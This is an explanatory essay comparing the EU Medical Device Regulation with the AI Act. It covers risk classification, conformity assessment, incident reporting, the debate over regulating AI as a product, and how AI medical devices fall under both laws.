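# The EU Medical Device Regulation as a model for high-risk AI obligations

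## How the EU regulates medical devices, and what the AI Act took from it

The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sets the conditions for selling medical devices in the European Union. It covers wheelchairs, pacemakers and hip implants, as well as software that helps diagnose disease. The regulation, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), replaced two directives from 1990 and 1993 and has applied since May 2021. The manufacturer must show that a device is safe and performs as intended, and for all but the lowest-risk devices an independent organisation checks the evidence before sale. No government office approves the device. The manufacturer must keep monitoring it once it is in use.

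The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies much the same method to artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI and places light obligations or none on most others. A "high-risk" group in between includes much of the AI in medical devices, as well as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The Act's requirements for this group are similar to those for medical devices. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the changes the EU made in July 2026.

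### The New Legislative Framework

Both laws follow the New Legislative Framework, an EU template for product rules that dates from 2008 and also shapes the law on toys, lifts and machinery. Under it, the legislature writes only general requirements, and European standards bodies work out the technical detail in harmonised standards. Once the European Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that products following it meet the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may depart from the standard, but then has to prove compliance without that presumption.

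Before a product can be sold, it must go through a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows it meets the law. The manufacturer carries this out alone or with a notified body, an independent and usually private organisation that a member state has designated for the task. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product, which can then be sold throughout the EU. National authorities enforce the rules once products are on the market.

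The MDR's recitals call for alignment with the framework only "where appropriate", and its rules on clinical evidence go well beyond anything a toy maker faces. The AI Act stays closer to the plain template. Chakraborty and Setty (2026), in *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act*, put the structural likeness of the two laws down to this common origin. Most steps in one have a counterpart in the other:

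| Step | MDR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Art. 2(12) | Art. 3(12) |
| Sorting by risk | Art. 51, Annex VIII: four classes | Art. 6, Annexes I and III: high-risk or not |
| Substantive requirements | Art. 5, Annex I | Arts. 8–15 |
| Clinical evaluation | Art. 61, Annex XIV | None |
| Quality management | Art. 10(9) | Art. 17 |
| Presumption from standards | Art. 8 | Art. 40 |
| Conformity assessment | Arts. 52–53 | Art. 43 |
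| Declaration and CE marking | Arts. 19–20 | Arts. 47–48 |
| Registration | Arts. 29 and 31 | Art. 49 (Annex III systems) |
| Monitoring after sale | Arts. 83–86 | Art. 72 |
| Incident reports | Arts. 87–89 | Art. 73 |

The standards for AI were still missing at the start of 2026. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists seven main drafts, of which only the one on quality management had completed its public enquiry. The standards bodies aimed to finish in the last quarter of the year.

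### Intended purpose and risk class

An assessment under the MDR starts from the product's intended purpose, which Article 2(12) defines as the use that the manufacturer gives for it on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in the clinical evaluation. This purpose also determines whether the product is a medical device. A program that its manufacturer sells for detecting pneumonia is a device, but an app for general well-being is not, and neither is a spreadsheet, even if a hospital ward depends on it. Manufacturers therefore have some control over which rules apply to them. Article 7 limits this control by forbidding them to suggest uses outside the purpose that was assessed.

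Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines "intended purpose" in nearly the same way as the Medical Device Regulation, with "provider" in place of "manufacturer". It adds that the purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use. Critics doubt that the concept suits AI systems with many possible uses.

The intended purpose also determines the risk class. The MDR has four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III), and Annex VIII sets out 22 rules for assigning a device to one of them. A manual wheelchair is in class I, a hearing aid in IIa, a ventilator in IIb and a pacemaker in III. If the manufacturer and the notified body disagree about the class, a national authority decides.

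Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I. Little diagnostic software can therefore stay in the lowest class. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which aims to simplify the device rules, would relax Rule 11, but the current rule still applies.

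The AI Act has no such scale of classes. Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, which include the MDR, or a safety component of such a product, and if that law also requires an outside assessment of the product. Whether AI software that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk therefore depends largely on Rule 11. Software in class IIa or above must be assessed by a notified body and so is high-risk, while class I software generally is not.

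A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, access to essential services, and law enforcement. A listed system is exempt if its provider shows that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that judgement and register the system in an EU database. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

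The AI Act applies the same set of requirements to every high-risk system, whatever its degree of risk. A class IIa program and a class III program therefore face the same list, although the MDR scrutinises the class III program much more closely. The Act asks providers to apply the list in light of the system's intended purpose, so the work may differ between systems. But it has no equivalent of the MDR's change from reviewing a sample of files to reviewing every device as risk rises.

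### Requirements and evidence

Annex I of the MDR contains the general safety and performance requirements. A device must perform as its manufacturer intends, and any remaining risk must be acceptable when weighed against the benefit to the patient. More specific provisions cover design, manufacture, labels and instructions. Software must give repeatable and reliable results, and its developers must follow the state of the art in areas such as testing and information security.

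Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act set the corresponding requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the AI system's life, as the MDR does for devices. Article 10 has no close equivalent in the MDR. It requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, and the provider must look for biases and correct them. Articles 11 to 13 require technical documentation, automatic logs and instructions for the user. Article 14 requires that a human overseer be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and requires the provider to state accuracy levels in the instructions.

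Article 9 of the AI Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but, unlike the MDR, does not require the provider to weigh that risk against a benefit. A related omission, the largest in the Act, is clinical evaluation. Article 61 of the MDR requires every device manufacturer to gather and assess clinical data on safety, performance and benefit. The data can come from studies of the device itself, literature on an equivalent device, or experience after sale. The manufacturer must specify and justify how much evidence the device needs. For implants and class III devices, the default is a clinical investigation, meaning a study on human subjects with ethics review and informed consent.

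A manufacturer can argue that clinical data would be inappropriate for a particular device and rely on laboratory tests instead, and some well-established products need no new investigation. BSI's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1359 and Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1451* (2026) reports that the Commission lengthened the list of such products in June 2026. By default, though, the manufacturer must show a benefit to patients. The MDR defines a benefit as a measurable outcome that matters to patients, or an improvement in their care or in public health.

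An AI provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. Articles 8 to 15 do not require the provider to study whether using the system makes people better off. The closest provision is in Article 10, which requires the provider to state its assumptions about what the data measure.

### Conformity assessment

Under Article 52 of the MDR, outside checks become more thorough as the device class rises. For class I, the manufacturer draws up the technical documentation and signs the declaration of conformity alone. If the device is sterile, has a measuring function or is a reusable surgical instrument, a notified body checks only that aspect. From class IIa upwards, a notified body audits the quality management system and reviews technical documentation. In class IIa, it reviews the documentation for at least one representative device per category. In class IIb, it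 does so for at least one per generic device group, which is a narrower set of similar devices. For most class IIb implants and all class III devices, it reviews the documentation for every device. Manufacturers in these classes can also choose other procedures, such as having the notified body examine a sample of the product.

The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees, but may not apply to two at once and must disclose any earlier refusal. The European Commission counted 51 notified bodies under the MDR in its 2025 proposal. Their certificates last at most five years. A notified body can restrict a device to certain groups of patients, order further studies once it is on sale, or suspend the certificate if the manufacturer stops meeting the requirements. For class III implants and some class IIb devices, a panel of independent experts may give an opinion on the clinical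 evidence.

The AI Act follows this system only in part. For AI in a medical device, Article 43 makes the AI requirements part of the assessment that the MDR already requires. The provider of a biometric system in Annex III can choose between a notified body and self-assessment if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it must use a notified body. In the other seven areas of Annex III, providers assess their own systems. Under Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation and confirms that the design process and the monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs the declaration and affixes the CE marking, as the manufacturer of a wheelchair does under the MDR.

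So the Act classes these systems as high-risk but gives them the procedure that the MDR reserves for its lowest-risk class. Critics object to this, and the Commission may extend outside assessment to these areas by delegated act. Until then, the outside check comes after sale, when market surveillance authorities can demand the technical documentation and training data, and can obtain the source code if those prove insufficient.

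Software changes more often than most devices, and Article 43 of the AI Act makes some allowance for this. A substantial modification of an AI system requires a new assessment, but if the system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Device manufacturers must run a post-market surveillance system that actively collects data on quality, performance and safety throughout the device's life. They must use the findings to update the risk analysis, the clinical evaluation and the instructions. They must also update a periodic safety report at least once a year for class IIb and III devices, and at least every two years for class IIa devices. The notified body reviews this report for class III devices and implants. Article 72 of the AI Act requires a similar monitoring system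 and plan, but sets no reporting interval and requires no outside review of reports. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the plan.

The duty to report serious incidents and correct their causes goes by the name of vigilance in device law. Here the borrowing is easiest to see, because the AI Act has the same three deadlines as the MDR:

| Latest time to report | MDR, Art. 87 | AI Act, Art. 73 |
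|---|---|---|
| 15 days | Serious incidents in general | Serious incidents in general |
| 10 days | Death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health | Death |
| 2 days | Serious public health threat | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

These deadlines are outer limits, and under both laws a company must report as soon as it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its product and the incident. The first report may be incomplete if a full one follows. During its investigation, the company must tell the authorities before altering the product in a way that could obscure the cause. The Commission's 2025 proposal would give device manufacturers more time to report incidents in the general category, but the current limit is still 15 days.

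The MDR and the AI Act differ more in what counts as a serious incident than in how quickly it must be reported. Under the MDR, an incident is serious if it led to grave harm or might have done so, so near misses count. A manufacturer who is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it. The AI Act covers only incidents that lead to harm, directly or indirectly, and has no rule for doubtful cases. But it recognises more kinds of harm, including serious damage to property or the environment and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

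### Fundamental rights and deployers

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider fundamental rights, alongside health and safety, when they analyse risks, check data for bias and design human oversight. The MDR protects the health and safety of patients, users and other people. A device that worked less well for one ethnic group would raise a question of performance under the MDR, and of both performance and discrimination under the AI Act. Chakraborty and Setty give the example of software that misses skin cancer on darker skin because its training data contained too few examples of it.

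Protecting rights before a product is sold is harder than ensuring device safety, because much depends on how the buyer uses the system. This helps explain why the Act also places duties on deployers, the organisations that use AI professionally. Under Article 26, they must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, and monitor the system's performance. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private companies must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

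The MDR requires much less of hospitals. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers, importers and distributors, and Article 1 leaves the organisation of health care to national law. Chakraborty and Setty point out that a "deployer" under the AI Act differs from a "user" under the MDR. The user is whoever operates the device, while the deployer may be the whole hospital.

### Two examples

Software that marks suspected cancer on chest scans for a radiologist to review, for example, is a medical device because its manufacturer sells it for detecting disease. Its output feeds into a diagnosis, so Rule 11 puts it at least in class IIa. Whether it belongs in a higher class depends on the harm that a wrong decision could do. A false alarm can lead to a surgical biopsy, which is enough for class IIb. A missed tumour can delay treatment until the cancer is incurable, which on a literal reading of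 the rule means class III.

Under guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, the committee of national device authorities, classification also depends on how much the clinician relies on the software's output. This favours class IIb for software that supports a radiologist who reads every scan anyway. A product that cleared scans as healthy with no human reader would be hard to keep out of class III.

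In either class, the manufacturer needs clinical evidence, such as a comparison of the software's marks with confirmed diagnoses in patients like those it will be used on. A notified body audits the company, and in class III it always examines the file for the specific product. After the sale, the manufacturer must produce yearly safety reports. It must also report faults that might have led to serious harm, such as an update that makes the software overlook small tumours, even if radiologists catch them in time. Because the software needs a notified body, it is also high-risk under the AI Act, which adds requirements on matters such as training data and logs.

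Software that ranks job applicants has no medical purpose, so the MDR does not apply. Nannini and colleagues place it under point 4(a) of Annex III, which makes it high-risk. The provider cannot use the exemption for minor tasks, because scoring people on their CVs is profiling. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, the provider must manage risks, check its data for bias, document the system and build in human oversight. It then completes the self-assessment, affixes the CE marking and registers the system in the EU database, all without a notified body.

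The provider must state how accurate the ranking is and by what measure. It does not have to study whether the top-ranked applicants become better employees, or whether the software's rankings are fairer than the choices of the recruiters who use it. The employer, as deployer, must have a competent person oversee the ranking and must tell applicants that it is using such a system. If the software marks down women in breach of EU equality law, the provider has 15 days to report this as a serious incident. If the same breach harms people across several member states, it may count as a widespread infringement, which must be reported within two days.

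## Whether AI can be regulated as a product

Since the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, lawyers have disagreed about whether the EU's method of regulating toys, lifts and pacemakers can also govern software that ranks job applicants or answers questions on any subject. Objections about fundamental rights, private standards bodies and general-purpose models would apply to almost any AI law that used the New Legislative Framework. The objection to self-assessment applies only to the AI Act's version, because the MDR combines a similar framework with outside assessors. Critics also point out that AI systems change after sale, which is a problem for the framework that the AI Act makes somewhat worse.

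### The case for the product model

Part of the case is constitutional, because the EU has only the powers that its treaties give it. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets it harmonise the rules of the internal market, but it has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights. The first recital of the Commission's proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, therefore gives a better-functioning internal market as the law's purpose, and lists health, safety and fundamental rights as public interests that the law also pursues. In *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, Marusvić argues that the EU now uses Article 114 not only to open up trade but also to build a regulated market that protects rights.

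Product law also already had working institutions. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, point to the established practice collected in the Commission's "Blue Guide" to product rules. They count ten agencies and departments in Ireland that already enforce the twenty product laws in Annex I. These authorities can order a company to correct or withdraw a product, so an error in the first assessment can be fixed later.

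Stating an AI system's intended purpose turns the vague question of whether it is safe into a claim that someone can test. In *Regulating AI in Europe*, Edwards (2022) gives the example of facial recognition software that a developer could sell either for checking entry to prisons or for watching shoppers to target advertising. Edwards writes that nobody can assess the risk of such a system in the abstract. This is a criticism of the Act, but it also explains why product law requires a stated purpose. Once the developer has specified prison entry, an assessor can measure how often the software rejects people who should be admitted, and whether it does so more often for people with darker skin.

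General requirements can also still apply as technology changes. The AI Act does not define AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out chains of actions with little human involvement. But Nannini and colleagues find that agents meet every element of the Act's definition of an AI system, which the legislature based on what a system does to avoid constant updating.

Kaminski and Selbst (2025), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, are more critical of the choice to regulate AI as a product. Article 1 puts the uptake of AI on an equal footing with the protection of health, safety and rights, and risk regulation often assumes that people must fix a technology so that they can use it. The Act bans some uses, but Kaminski and Selbst consider the bans narrow. They would have preferred lawmakers to treat many of these systems as bureaucratic decision-making, which is what the systems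 replace.

### Harm to fundamental rights

Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Article 9 lets a provider sell a high-risk system once the remaining risk is acceptable. This approach makes sense for a pacemaker lead. Engineers can measure how often it fails and reduce the rate, and patients accept the remaining failures because the device keeps them alive.

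Kaminski and Selbst object that EU law on rights is usually concerned with whether someone has violated a right, regardless of how much measurable harm results. An employer who rejects one applicant in a thousand because of ethnic origin still violates that applicant's rights, even though the rate is low. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the acceptance of residual risk as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, warn that combining product safety with fundamental rights can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two traditions. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, regard the language of rights in EU technology law as cover for managing risk and keeping institutions stable. They conclude that other countries should not copy the EU in the belief that its rules are about rights.

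*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues in defence of the Act that the two ideas of risk are compatible. On this account, the analysis starts with the system's purpose, then weighs potential harm to people's rights against the legitimate aims of the provider or deployer, which may themselves rest on a right such as the freedom to conduct a business. The result is the risk the system would pose without any regulation.

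EU law does balance most rights in roughly this way. The Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, permits limits on a right if they are proportionate and leave its essence intact. Even a hiring rule that disadvantages one group can be lawful if the employer has a good enough reason for it. So the claim that rights are never a matter of degree is too strong. But in a lawsuit a judge weighs the rights after hearing from the person affected, whereas under Article 9 the provider does so before the system has affected anyone and has no duty to publish the result.

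Providers also have little past practice to guide them. The Act's recitals mention 17 rights of particular relevance, from human dignity to environmental protection. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, welcome the move from voluntary AI ethics codes to binding accountability, but call experience in testing products against fundamental rights "extremely rare". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, kept principles that companies had already applied for years under an older directive.

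Their answer is to treat the Act's early years as a period of learning, in which regulators, companies and affected groups share what they find. The Act supports this in part by letting providers develop systems under supervision in a "regulatory sandbox" and test them in real conditions on consenting people. This is a sensible plan for regulators, but it offers less to the people these systems will be used to assess in the meantime.

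Enforcement is also difficult because many of the authorities have a background in product safety. In the national plans that Kaminski and Selbst reviewed, Finland relied on its existing market surveillance authorities, with the transport and communications agency as the contact point. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, while Luxembourg and Malta chose their data protection authorities, which have more experience with rights.

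The GDPR lets individuals sue companies and regulators, and these cases have allowed the EU's Court of Justice to develop privacy law. The AI Act creates no such right. In 2022, Edwards criticised the draft for giving the people affected by AI almost no role. The final Act lets them complain to a market surveillance authority and, under Article 86, demand an explanation of certain decisions. A court in Sofia has referred questions about Article 86 to the Court of Justice in a dispute over automatically generated phone bills.

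Other laws fill part of the gap. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers software, which Kaminski and Selbst overlook when they write that the EU has no harmonised product liability law to back up the Act. Under the directive, people can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data. They cannot claim for discrimination alone, so a rejected job applicant has to rely on equality law instead. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Court of Justice has let individuals rely directly on the Charter's provisions on non-discrimination, working time and effective remedies, but not on workers' right to information and consultation.

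The objection is therefore weakest for medical devices, where most of the harm is physical and manufacturers have long experience of measuring it, and strongest for uses such as hiring and policing.

### Value judgements in standards

The Act leaves much of the detail, such as how a provider should test for bias, to two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) called them arguably the most important actors in the draft law, although its text mentioned neither. Standards are voluntary, but following them is cheaper and legally safer, so in practice providers tend to treat them as binding.

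A technical standard can contain moral choices. A standard on bias might require hiring software to shortlist equal shares of male and female applicants, or to wrongly accept and wrongly reject men and women at equal rates. If the share of qualified applicants differs between men and women, software that does better than chance cannot meet both requirements. Somebody has to choose between them, and an engineering committee has no special authority to do so.

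The limits of a law also carry over to the standards based on it. *It's complicated* (2025), a paper on the Act's non-discrimination rules, considers a law that requires bias tests on a system's input data but not on its output. A standard may then require no more than the law does, and compliance can create a false sense of safety.

The people with the most at stake seldom take part in drafting the standards. Lewis and colleagues report that large multinationals supply most of the experts, because the work is slow and highly technical and few charities or small firms can keep it up. CEN and CENELEC can also adopt texts from the international bodies ISO and IEC, where European civil society has even less influence. Their drafting guidelines keep legal compliance out of standards, so material on rights and ethics tends to end up in non-binding technical reports.

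Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also raise a constitutional problem. The European Parliament has no binding veto over harmonised standards, and EU case law restricts delegating rule-making power to private bodies. In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. As standards come to resemble law, it becomes harder to defend how private committees make them.

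Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues instead that because the risks of AI include violations of rights, standards for reducing those risks should address rights openly. In Ho-Dac's view, such standards can show engineers what a legal duty means for their work, and the legislature does not abandon its role by requesting them. Ho-Dac, a volunteer member of France's AI standards committee, accepts that many criticisms of the standardisation process are valid.

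The process does have public checks. The Commission requests the standards and decides whether to cite them, and member states and the Parliament can object. If the standards are inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". Kaminski and Selbst doubt that the Commission would use these powers firmly to protect rights. The Court of Justice has twice struck down data-transfer arrangements that the Commission had agreed with the United States, both times because they violated fundamental rights.

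Device standards also contain value judgements, since any safety threshold reflects a view of how much risk people should bear. But manufacturers and patients largely agree on what an injury is, while people disagree about what makes a hiring decision fair. Common specifications would at least let a public body decide what counts as fair, so the objection is a stronger argument against private drafting than against detailed rules.

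### Self-assessment and the medicines model

Kaminski and Selbst read the Act's reliance on self-assessment for most of Annex III as putting safety ahead of fundamental rights, because AI with safety implications goes to an outside assessor and most AI that threatens fundamental rights does not. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted in 2021 that notified bodies created specifically for the AI Act might never have any work, because even providers of biometric systems could avoid them once standards existed. The final Act kept that option.

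The 2008 EU decision that set up the framework justifies self-assessment on the grounds that a manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail, and so is best placed to assess the product. But this knowledge doesn't make the manufacturer impartial, and the MDR requires a notified body for every device from class IIa upwards.

Edwards argued that self-certification alone would not produce safe AI, citing the poor record of self-regulation in online privacy. Edwards acknowledged that outside certification costs money, may hold back innovation and could drive companies to laxer jurisdictions. One compromise would be self-certification before sale and an outside audit afterwards, on a fixed schedule or when something goes wrong.

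Notified bodies do not guarantee rigour. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that these firms outsource so much that outsiders know little about their work. But notified bodies also explain the rules to companies and tell regulators where those rules cause trouble. For the systems in Annex III, the AI Act largely gives up this exchange.

A stricter alternative is approval by a public authority, such as the European Medicines Agency, which examines the evidence on a medicine before it can go on sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that also published Edwards's paper, proposed something similar for AI in *Safe before sale* (2023). It used the US Food and Drug Administration as a template for overseeing foundation models, the large models on which many AI products run. The AI Act contains a small precedent: when a biometric system for the police or immigration authorities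 needs an outside assessment, a market surveillance authority does it instead of a notified body.

Approving AI systems the way medicines are approved would provide the independence that self-assessment lacks, and could also require evidence of benefit. It suits AI less well in other ways, because providers keep updating their software, whereas a medicine's composition stays the same after its trials. The authority also approves a medicine for particular conditions, which presupposes a definite purpose. Approval would therefore work best for systems with one use and a measurable outcome, such as those that detect cancer, though a competent notified body could assess those systems too.

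### Systems that change after sale

Edwards wrote that "AI is not a dishwasher." New data, new uses and new connections to other software can change how an AI system behaves and what risks it poses. Many parties may also help produce it. In one of Edwards's examples, an academic publishes a training algorithm, a start-up uses it to train a model, and a cloud company builds that model into a service. A government department then buys the service to deal with the public. The system might become high-risk only at this last step, when the department may have neither the training data nor the legal right to change the model.

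The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but not after planned changes to a system that keeps learning in use. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The exception for planned changes, in Article 43(4), applies only if the provider described in the technical documentation both the changes and how the system will stay compliant.

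Suppose a company sells software that marks tumours on chest scans and learns to adjust its alarm threshold to each hospital's scanners. In the first assessment, the company can specify how far the threshold may move, which data will be used to adjust it and what test each new setting must pass. Adjustments within those limits need no new assessment. If the company later retrains the software to detect heart disease as well, the product's intended purpose changes and it must be assessed again.

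This works well for changes that a provider can describe beforehand. AI agents are harder, because an agent may accumulate memories and revise its plans in response to feedback without a new release from the provider. Nannini and colleagues call this runtime behavioural drift and conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift cannot be traced cannot currently satisfy the Act. As of early 2026, the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, had published no guidance on where permitted adaptation ends and substantial modification begins.

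A provider's inability to predict how an AI system will behave does not clearly count against regulating AI as a product. A manufacturer who could not predict how a pacemaker would behave next month would not get a certificate for it either.

A clearer weakness of the AI Act's version is that, for most systems in Annex III, nobody outside the company reviews the plan for future changes before sale. A provider who words the plan broadly could avoid new assessments for years, until an authority asks for the file. By contrast, under the MDR, a notified body must approve changes to a class III device that could affect its safety or performance, and the certificate eventually expires.

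### Models with no single purpose

A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can perform a wide range of tasks competently. Kaminski and Selbst consider such models a poor fit for a law that expects each product to have a particular use.

A chatbot that gives medical advice is not a medical device so long as its maker gives it no medical purpose, however many people consult it about their health. Software sold for diagnosing chest pain would be a medical device in class IIa or higher. A chatbot whose terms of use state that it is not for medical purposes could respond to a user's description of chest pain by suggesting indigestion and recommending an antacid, and still not be a device. But a company that advertised its chatbot for checking symptoms could not rely on that disclaimer, because sales material also counts towards the intended purpose.

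The AI Act gives much the same result, because a system's high-risk status also depends largely on its intended purpose. Article 9 requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but only for systems that are already high-risk.

If another company builds a symptom checker on the same model and sells it for diagnosis, that company becomes the manufacturer under the MDR and the provider under the AI Act, so it is responsible for a model it did not make. Edwards raised this problem in 2022, when a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, put the duties on the downstream company and relieved the model's supplier of liability. Edwards proposed that the two share responsibility and that the downstream company have a right to access the training or testing data.

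Lawmakers accepted much of the objection. Lewis and colleagues recount that powerful general-purpose models might have fallen outside a framework designed for products with a specific purpose, so the legislature added separate rules for them. These rules apply to the model regardless of its intended purpose, while the high-risk rules apply to systems built on it. Model providers must generally keep technical documentation, give downstream companies information about the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which in principle include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their providers must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

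The Commission supervises the model providers itself. Until harmonised standards exist, providers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice that the Commission approved in August 2025. More than a thousand stakeholders contributed to the code, but Kaminski and Selbst note that model companies had privileged access to the latest drafts. The worry about who writes the detailed rules also applies here.

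The separate rules help the company with the symptom checker, which now has a right to information about the model, though not to the training data. They do less for the person with chest pain, because they set no general standard for the accuracy of a chatbot's medical answers. Lawmakers could close this gap by classifying software according to its foreseeable uses. But people ask general chatbots about their health, legal disputes and debts, so a single chatbot might then have to satisfy the rules for medical devices and for several areas of Annex III.

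## Whether AI medical devices need one law or two

Most medical devices that contain AI fall under both the MDR and the AI Act. Manufacturers and the European Commission want only the device rules to apply directly, while assessment companies and patient-safety campaigners want to keep the AI Act's requirements as well. Lawmakers left devices under both laws when they adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI in July 2026, but a separate reform of the device rules has reopened the question.

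### Which devices fall under both laws

The main official guidance is the *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025) from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG). The MDCG endorsed this non-binding guidance jointly with the AI Board, the equivalent committee of member states for the AI Act. The FAQ also covers the IVDR, the related law on tests of samples such as blood and tissue.

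Article 6(1) of the AI Act makes AI in a medical device high-risk only if the device needs a notified body, and MDCG reads this condition literally. A class I device with a measuring function meets it, even though the notified body checks only that function. Some products that the MDR covers despite their having no medical purpose, such as hair-removal lasers, also meet it.

Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts software that a hospital develops for its own use from outside assessment, provided the hospital shows that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. Exempt software does not meet the AI Act's condition for treating medical devices as high-risk, which is that they need outside assessment. A hospital may therefore build its own program for finding tumours without following the high-risk rules, while a company that sold the same program would have to follow them. Some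 in-house software could still be high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act, which includes the triage of emergency patients.

MDCG also confirms that high-risk status under the AI Act does not put a device in a higher MDR class. But a device's MDR class does affect whether it is high-risk under the AI Act, so reforming the device rules could narrow the AI Act in a second way. If the Commission's relaxed version of Rule 11 moved some software into class I, that software would generally stop being high-risk under Article 6(1), even without any change to the AI Act.

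### What a manufacturer can merge

Article 8(2) of the AI Act lets manufacturers build the Act's testing, reporting and documentation into the procedures they already have under the MDR, and MDCG strongly encourages them to do so. A manufacturer can keep its quality management system, add any of the thirteen aspects listed in the AI Act that the system lacks, and extend its risk management to cover risks to fundamental rights. Article 11(2) calls for a single set of technical documentation, and under Article 43 the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the MDR assessment.

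Manufacturers that merge the paperwork must still meet the new requirements. For the software that marks suspected cancer on chest scans, the MDR already requires robust clinical data that represent the patients it is meant for. Article 10 of the AI Act also regulates the data used to train and tune the software, which the manufacturer must check for bias.

The software must also record events automatically throughout its lifetime. If a patient's tumour went unnoticed, these logs could help an investigator find out which version of the software had processed the scan and what it had marked. MDCG expects logs to help reveal biases that tests before sale missed. The design must let the radiologist oversee and overrule the software.

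### Incident reports

Article 73(10) of the AI Act means that manufacturers don't have to report the same injury under both laws. For AI in medical devices, it limits incident reporting under the Act to breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The MDR's vigilance system already collects reports of physical harm, but it has no category for discrimination or other breaches of rights.

If software misses skin cancer on darker skin and the late diagnosis seriously harms a patient, the manufacturer must report the harm under the MDR. EU law prohibits racial discrimination in health care. If the software's failures breach that prohibition, the manufacturer must also report the breach under the AI Act, to an authority the member state has chosen for the purpose.

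Article 73(10) also exempts AI medical devices from the AI Act's requirement to report other categories of incident, such as serious damage to property or the environment. The requirement still applies to other kinds of AI system.

### The case for the device law alone

MedTech Europe, which represents device manufacturers, argues that the risk an AI component poses to a patient cannot be separated from the device. The group's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of pathology software for detecting cancer. The manufacturer must already demonstrate the software's clinical validity, monitor it after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. MedTech Europe says a separate assessment of the AI would duplicate this work "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check", and it makes the same argument about glucose monitors that use AI.

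This overstates the duplication, since Article 43 does not create a separate assessment. But one assessment can still be more work under two laws than under one. The manufacturer has to follow two sets of standards and guidance, and some of their terms, such as "deployer" and "user", do not match. The notified body needs staff who can judge compliance with both laws.

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, has estimated the duplicate costs at up to €600,000 in the first year, which would be a serious expense for a small company with one product. But the figure is an upper limit, so it does not show what a typical manufacturer would pay, and the association's members want the duplication removed. The actual cost will depend heavily on how much of the duplicate work a manufacturer can merge.

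There is also a medical argument for relying on the MDR. Its clinical evaluation looks at how well a device works on patients, which matters more to them than the composition of the training data. Software trained on unrepresentative scans should perform worse in a study of representative patients, and MDCG advises manufacturers to collect data that reflect patients' age, sex, ethnicity and medical conditions. So even without the AI Act, a good clinical evaluation may find bias that harms health.

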